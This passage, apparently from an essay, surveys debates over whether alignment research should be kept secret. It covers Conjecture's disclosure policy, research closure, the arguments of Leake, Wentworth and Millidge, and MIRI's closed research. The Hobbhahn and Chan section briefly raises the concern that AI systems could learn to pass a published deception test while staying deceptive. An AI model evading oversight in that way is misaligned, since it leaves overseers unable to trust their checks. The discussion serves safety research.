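Conjecture also listed five things its staff should presume dangerous to reveal. Three are unsurprising: code that trains networks faster, a new technique for doing so, and a specific theory that leads to such a technique. The other two are that Conjecture has used a published technique for faster training and that it is interested in one, since either fact could draw attention to the technique. By that standard, a company that announces a discovery may reveal something dangerous even if it withholds its methods.

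Commenters expected the policy to be slow. One, from the organization that runs LessWrong, warned that consulting outsiders turns days into months. The same person thought Leahy would struggle to plan strategy if nobody else knew all the secrets he did. Another reader complained that Conjecture had described a process but given hardly any criteria. A researcher with a new idea wants to know whether it is dangerous and why, but beyond the five examples, the policy left that judgment to project leaders and the coordinator. Conjecture had said it would write better guidelines after some months of using the policy. Wentworth's post gives a test for which results are dangerous but little guidance on who should apply it, so an organization could sensibly use both the policy and the post.

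In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares proposed a network of researchers from many organizations who would share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. People often call this research closure. Soares supported interpretability research and guessed that it wasn't yet close to insights that would greatly improve AI. He also thought it was important to grow the field and that secrecy would hinder this. But he expected that a field successful enough to help with alignment would stumble on serious capability gains first, and he wanted it to go private before then. He thought it was much more urgent to close down open research aimed directly at capabilities.

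This would hold research back less than having each researcher work alone. But a network large enough to be useful would struggle to keep secrets. By Conjecture's arithmetic, if 300 people are each 99% reliable, the chance that all of them keep a secret is about 5%. Closure on that scale would mostly delay leaks, though a delay of a year or two might be worth having. Soares also left open when to close the field. If each group waits for an obviously dangerous result, the field will already have published the pieces needed to reach it.

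Tamsin Leake went furthest, arguing in a 2024 LessWrong post that almost any research on AI could be an exfohazard and that alignment researchers should discuss theirs only in private, with people they trust. Far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and she thought alignment was the harder problem, so a result that helps both will usually help capabilities more. She rejected the arguments that a small effect is excusable and that an idea is harmless to repeat once it is public. If a ship has 85% sailed, she wrote, researchers shouldn't bring that up to 87%. She admitted that no good system for private sharing existed. In the meantime, she advised researchers to keep their ideas to themselves and, if they found that too hard, to stop thinking about AI.

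She was less absolute in the comments, where she said she mainly wanted people to weigh the effects before publishing. She thought research on which goals to give an AI was usually fine to share, unlike research on how to make it adopt them.

One commenter answered Leake with a calculation. More than ten times as many people seem to work on capabilities as on safety. If every safety researcher were equally talented and switched to capabilities full time, capabilities progress would speed up by less than 10%. If safety researchers stopped publishing and this made their work half as productive, safety progress would fall by 50%. The comparison assumes that safety work helps capabilities no more than an equal amount of direct capabilities work does. Another commenter disputed this assumption, citing the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which came out of safety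 research and helped OpenAI turn an odd text predictor into a popular product. The first commenter was skeptical of the example. Leake's advice only makes sense if such cases are fairly common, or if one of them could be bad enough to outweigh what the field would lose by not publishing.

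## The case for more openness

One commenter on Wentworth's post thought the "nobody cares" model is self-defeating, because alignment research only helps if it reaches somebody who can use it. The commenter didn't expect to build an aligned AGI alone, so whoever did build one would have to know about the work. Even if the commenter joined that project, it would first have to attract money and talent, which is hard to do with research nobody has heard of.

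The commenter also wanted collaborators. Their research agenda had many open problems and needed closer to ten people than a thousand, but fame would help attract the best ten. A later phase might need neuroscientists or hardware engineers. Many potential recruits are computer scientists who care about status, as the commenter admitted they did too, and a field that is deliberately kept uninteresting can't offer them much of it.

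Wentworth replied that the right readers don't need publicity because they know what to look for. Someone who has thought hard about alignment will eventually ask how to find human concepts inside a machine's model of the world, or how to keep a system's goals from drifting. An engineer who just wants to build AGI is much less likely to ask. Wentworth granted that some steps would take a large community, such as matching many concepts to their representations in a trained network. But he thought that work mainly required the tools to be widely known, and that some of the theory could stay obscure.

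This is hard to reconcile with his concession to Byrnes that a pioneer working toward AGI might well search for technical work on abstraction and find his. In his own subject, some of the people he hopes will miss the work know what to look for. Obscurity works better for questions that only alignment researchers ask, such as how to stop goals from drifting. But those answers are the safest to publicize, so researchers gain little by keeping them obscure.

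The commenter could also imagine a group that would build an unaligned AGI if alignment research were obscure, but would use the research if it were famous. Wentworth had a reason to worry less about such groups. He told another commenter that solving alignment takes a very detailed understanding of intelligence, so any team that could do it could easily build AGI too. If so, the theorists can build the system themselves, without persuading a company to adopt their ideas. The other commenter doubted that they would have enough engineers and computing power, and someone replied that hundreds of millions of dollars were probably available for a worthwhile project. But large companies have built the most powerful systems so far, and if that continues, the theory will have to reach engineers who have never heard of Wentworth.

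The commenter who called the model self-defeating accepted that publishing might speed up AGI, but thought AGI was more likely to go well if it came from theoretical insight than from trial and error, even if it came sooner. In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan saw a weakness in a similar argument about interpretability. Developers might use an insight to build a network that is both more efficient and easier to understand, then quickly modify it by trial and error until it is hard to understand again.

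Another commenter had looked into extreme secrecy and mostly decided against it. This person thought publishing carried a real danger, because other researchers might build on an obscure result until it ended up in a flashy demo. But secrecy makes it harder to collaborate and recruit, and most researchers can't support themselves without showing their work. The commenter thought the most likely catastrophe was a company or government building AGI without adequate safeguards, because no alignment solution existed or because the builders didn't know of one.

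Ceasing to publish can also reveal a secret. The same commenter quoted a story about American and British physicists who stopped publishing on atomic energy in 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the silence and cited it in a letter to Stalin as an argument for building a bomb. Well-known alignment researchers who stopped publishing on a promising subject could send a similar signal.

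### Trading capabilities for alignment

If some acceleration is acceptable, the rule of thumb about ratios is one way to decide how much. Suppose the rest of the world produces 0.1 units of alignment for every unit of capabilities. The rule then favors publishing a paper that adds 2 units of alignment and 10 of capabilities, because the world gains 2 units of alignment and loses only the 1 unit it would otherwise have produced alongside those 10 units of capabilities.

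A version of this rule had already come up under Kosoy's 2020 post, where someone replied that it can fail for a researcher who produces a series of results. Suppose the world produces 10 units of capabilities a year, and you normally publish one paper a year that adds 1.5 units of alignment and almost no capabilities. The paper in the example brings AGI a year closer. The world then loses its usual 1 unit of alignment and the 1.5 units from one of your future papers, so publishing gains 2 units but loses 2.5. A researcher whose usual work is better therefore has more reason to be careful about publishing something that only just beats the average.

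You could fix this by counting your own research in the average, but then the average would depend on which papers you publish, which is what you wanted to use the rule to decide.

According to the same reply, the world's progress may not be predictable enough for the rule. If research is heading toward failure on average, the main hope is a stroke of luck, and faster progress leaves less time for one. Suppose, for example, that ordinary papers will never be enough and each year brings a 3% chance of a breakthrough that solves alignment. The chance of success is about 46% if AGI is twenty years away and 44% if it is nineteen. A paper that brings AGI a year closer therefore does harm even if its ratio is better than average, unless it also makes the breakthrough more likely.

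One person who had argued for improving the ratio said the original idea was to recruit capabilities researchers. Even if they continue their usual work, getting them to produce some alignment results as well is a gain, provided this doesn't speed up the usual work. This is a good argument for publishing where they will see it, though that condition is a big one. The same person had also argued that AI safety was too small a field to contribute much to capabilities even if it tried, but took this back. The argument obviously fails if safety researchers are good enough to solve alignment. The calculation that commenters used against Leake has the same problem, because it assumed that safety researchers were no more talented than everyone else.

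### What secrecy does to judgment

To apply any of these rules, you have to estimate how much a result would help capabilities. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who had once favored secrecy, argued in 2023 that secrecy makes people worse at making that estimate. If you hide an idea, nobody can tell you it is wrong or that somebody has already tried it. He said he had often heard people call an idea extremely dangerous, then learned the details and found that it had been in the machine learning literature for several years, with very mixed results.

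He thought this was easy to explain. Checking whether an idea is new takes a long search, and there is little reason to do it for an idea you have already decided not to pursue. Even a thorough search can mislead you, because researchers struggle to publish failures. Several PhD students may have tried and abandoned a simple idea that seems missing from the literature.

Secrecy also rewards exaggeration. A researcher who claims to have a dangerous secret sounds brilliant and responsible, and nobody can check the claim. Millidge compared this to a market in which nobody can bet against an overpriced asset. Within an organization, access to secrets becomes a sign of rank, and leaders can avoid criticism by saying their reasons are too dangerous to share. He warned that a dishonest leader could use secrecy rules to threaten whistleblowers.

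A common proposal is to let a small group of trusted people review ideas in private. Millidge expected such a group to have too many ideas to review, and he doubted that most of the insights needed for alignment would come from people who are already prominent. Einstein, for example, was a patent clerk when he made his early discoveries, and he would have had little to build on if the leading physics professors had shared their work only with one another. Capabilities researchers share their work freely and get quick feedback from experiments, so Millidge thought a secretive alignment field would fall further behind.

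Millidge gave no figures or named examples, so it is hard to know how common these problems are. He could also judge only the ideas that people eventually let him see, and a researcher with a dangerous idea has the most reason to keep it hidden. But his account fits Wentworth's view that most clever ideas fail. Wentworth is content for most people to ignore his theory, while Millidge thinks a theorist should want as many people as possible to read the theory and point out what is wrong.

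Millidge would call a finding infohazardous only if it met four conditions. There must be strong evidence that it advances capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and that it works on real systems at scale. The machine learning community must not already know about it, and it must have no implications for safety.

The table applies these conditions literally to the kinds of results discussed so far, assuming each one is new.

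| Result | Wentworth's principles | Millidge's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A forty-page theorem with no algorithm | Publish | Publish |
| An untested idea for training networks ten times faster | Keep private | Publish |
| The same idea after it works at scale | Keep private | Keep private |
| A safety method that also greatly improves capabilities | Keep private | Publish |
| An alignment theory that amounts to a recipe for AGI | Keep private, perhaps with protection from spies | Publish |

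Very little would remain secret. Millidge told readers to use common sense and not to treat his argument as absolute, so he presumably wouldn't publish a recipe for AGI. But the last two rows are a problem for his fourth condition, because even a small safety benefit exempts a very dangerous result. Weighing the benefit against the danger would be better.

Requiring evidence first is more reasonable, since it stops people from treating every untested idea as a threat. But a researcher could then post the faster training idea before finding out whether it works, and a reader might run the test instead. Keeping the idea private for a few weeks of testing would avoid this with little downside.

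### Choosing an audience

Hobbhahn and Chan took a middle position in a 2023 post about mechanistic interpretability. Most of the post also applies to other alignment research. They began with five reasons to publish. Alignment is probably too hard for a few people to solve alone, and newcomers can't build on documents they never see. Publications help researchers and organizations earn recognition and draw outsiders into the field. People also check their work more carefully when they know others will read it.

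Hobbhahn and Chan, however, worried about publishing, mainly because of capabilities. They also worried that developers might train their systems to pass a published test for deception, and that the systems could learn to pass while remaining deceptive in ways the test doesn't cover. Hobbhahn and Chan suggested holding back some tests for this reason, which applies even when a result is useless for capabilities.

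They saw options between publishing everywhere and telling nobody. A private document can reach a few trusted people, while a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum reaches readers they thought were unusually likely to care about alignment. A public preprint reaches academics, and a conference paper reaches more of them. These audiences can overlap, since a popular Twitter thread can bring a forum post to a wide academic audience.

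Hobbhahn and Chan recommended starting with the private document if a result could greatly advance capabilities. New insights into how networks work deserve the most caution, while further evidence for a known finding carries very little risk. They thought most of the direct benefit to alignment came from a small community working on similar problems, so a limited release can preserve much of it. However, the private circle usually excludes newcomers to the field, who lose the chance to learn from the work or contribute to it.

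A record of harmless publications is only weak evidence that the next one will be safe. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a few findings would have most of the impact, good or bad, so someone who has published five minor results without harm shouldn't conclude that a major one will be harmless too.

The people they asked for opinions disagreed. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought choosing what to research mattered more than deciding whether to publish it. In his view, if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher probably should have worked on something else. He wanted a large field that admired people for understanding models rather than for improving the models' scores, and he considered "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. He also thought newcomers worried far too much, since a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone a dangerous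 breakthrough.

Stephen Casper agreed that it is often best to avoid work that is too risky to publish. He added that many techniques for making networks easier to understand also make them perform worse, which is a good reason to publish those techniques. Another respondent, who was more worried about the consequences of success, thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training it, that worked about as well as GPT-2. That understanding would probably lead to huge capability gains, so the respondent wanted researchers to start setting up confidentiality agreements before they needed them.

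Nanda's advice is useful when the danger is obvious from the start, as with a project to make training faster. It is less useful for research like the induction heads work, whose use for capabilities became clear only later. Even researchers who choose topics carefully will sometimes have to decide whether to publish a result that unexpectedly helps capabilities.

In the comments, one person praised Anthropic's work on the inner workings of transformers but thought publishing it had probably done harm, because improving networks seemed easier than understanding them and far more people were trying to do it. Someone else saw a huge benefit in attracting researchers to the subject. The first person suggested doing that through invitation-only workshops. These could attract some talented people with less risk, but the organizers would have to know whom to invite, and they would miss talented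 people they had never heard of.

### Closed research at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, provides some evidence about what happens when an alignment group does most of its work in private. Nate Soares explained in MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) that most results would stay internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI was looking for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to understand and align than the usual way of training neural networks.

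Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain why he couldn't tell whether success would be dangerous. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. It shows how large the errors in a calculation might be but doesn't make computers faster. If alignment theory turned out to be like that, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognize a photograph of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of methods that can. If alignment theory was more like probability theory, publishing it might speed up AI, and it could take five or ten years to find out.

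He also argued that secrecy helps people think. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, often without quite meaning to. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where they agreed not to share anything. This may be compatible with Millidge's view, since privacy could help people come up with ideas while making it harder to discover which ones are bad. Secrecy may not have helped everyone, though. One LessWrong commenter had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing" for some people.

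MIRI expected substantially more trouble with recruitment, funding, outside feedback and collaboration, but thought research would still go significantly faster overall. Recruitment held up at first. In its *2018 in review* (2019), MIRI reported three new research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and predicted that it would reach six to eight hires by the end of 2019. Donors also kept supporting it. By December 2020 it had received about $6.4 million that year, plus a new award of $563,000, and it held no formal winter fundraiser, partly because support had been strong.

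In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the research project he had been most excited about had "largely failed." He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus, partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares didn't know whether it had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. He didn't list secrecy as a possible cause, though poor execution could include a lack of outside criticism.

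MIRI is one institute working on an unusually hard problem. Its slow progress is some evidence against the speed-up it had predicted, but the same people might have been even slower working in public. MIRI's public work isn't a fair comparison, since the institute described it as unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

MIRI also didn't think that researchers elsewhere, many of whom published their work, had done much better. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It said that the field had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI," and that most researchers were avoiding the hardest parts of the problem. Someone who thinks more highly of the published research would judge the comparison with MIRI differently.

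Outsiders also had little chance to work out why the project failed. When it stopped being MIRI's main focus in 2020, most of the institute's research was still private, so anyone elsewhere with a similar idea couldn't easily learn from the attempt. MIRI wasn't sure the project was a dead end, though, so publishing it might not have been safe. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the underlying theory, and a few were trying to rescue the work.
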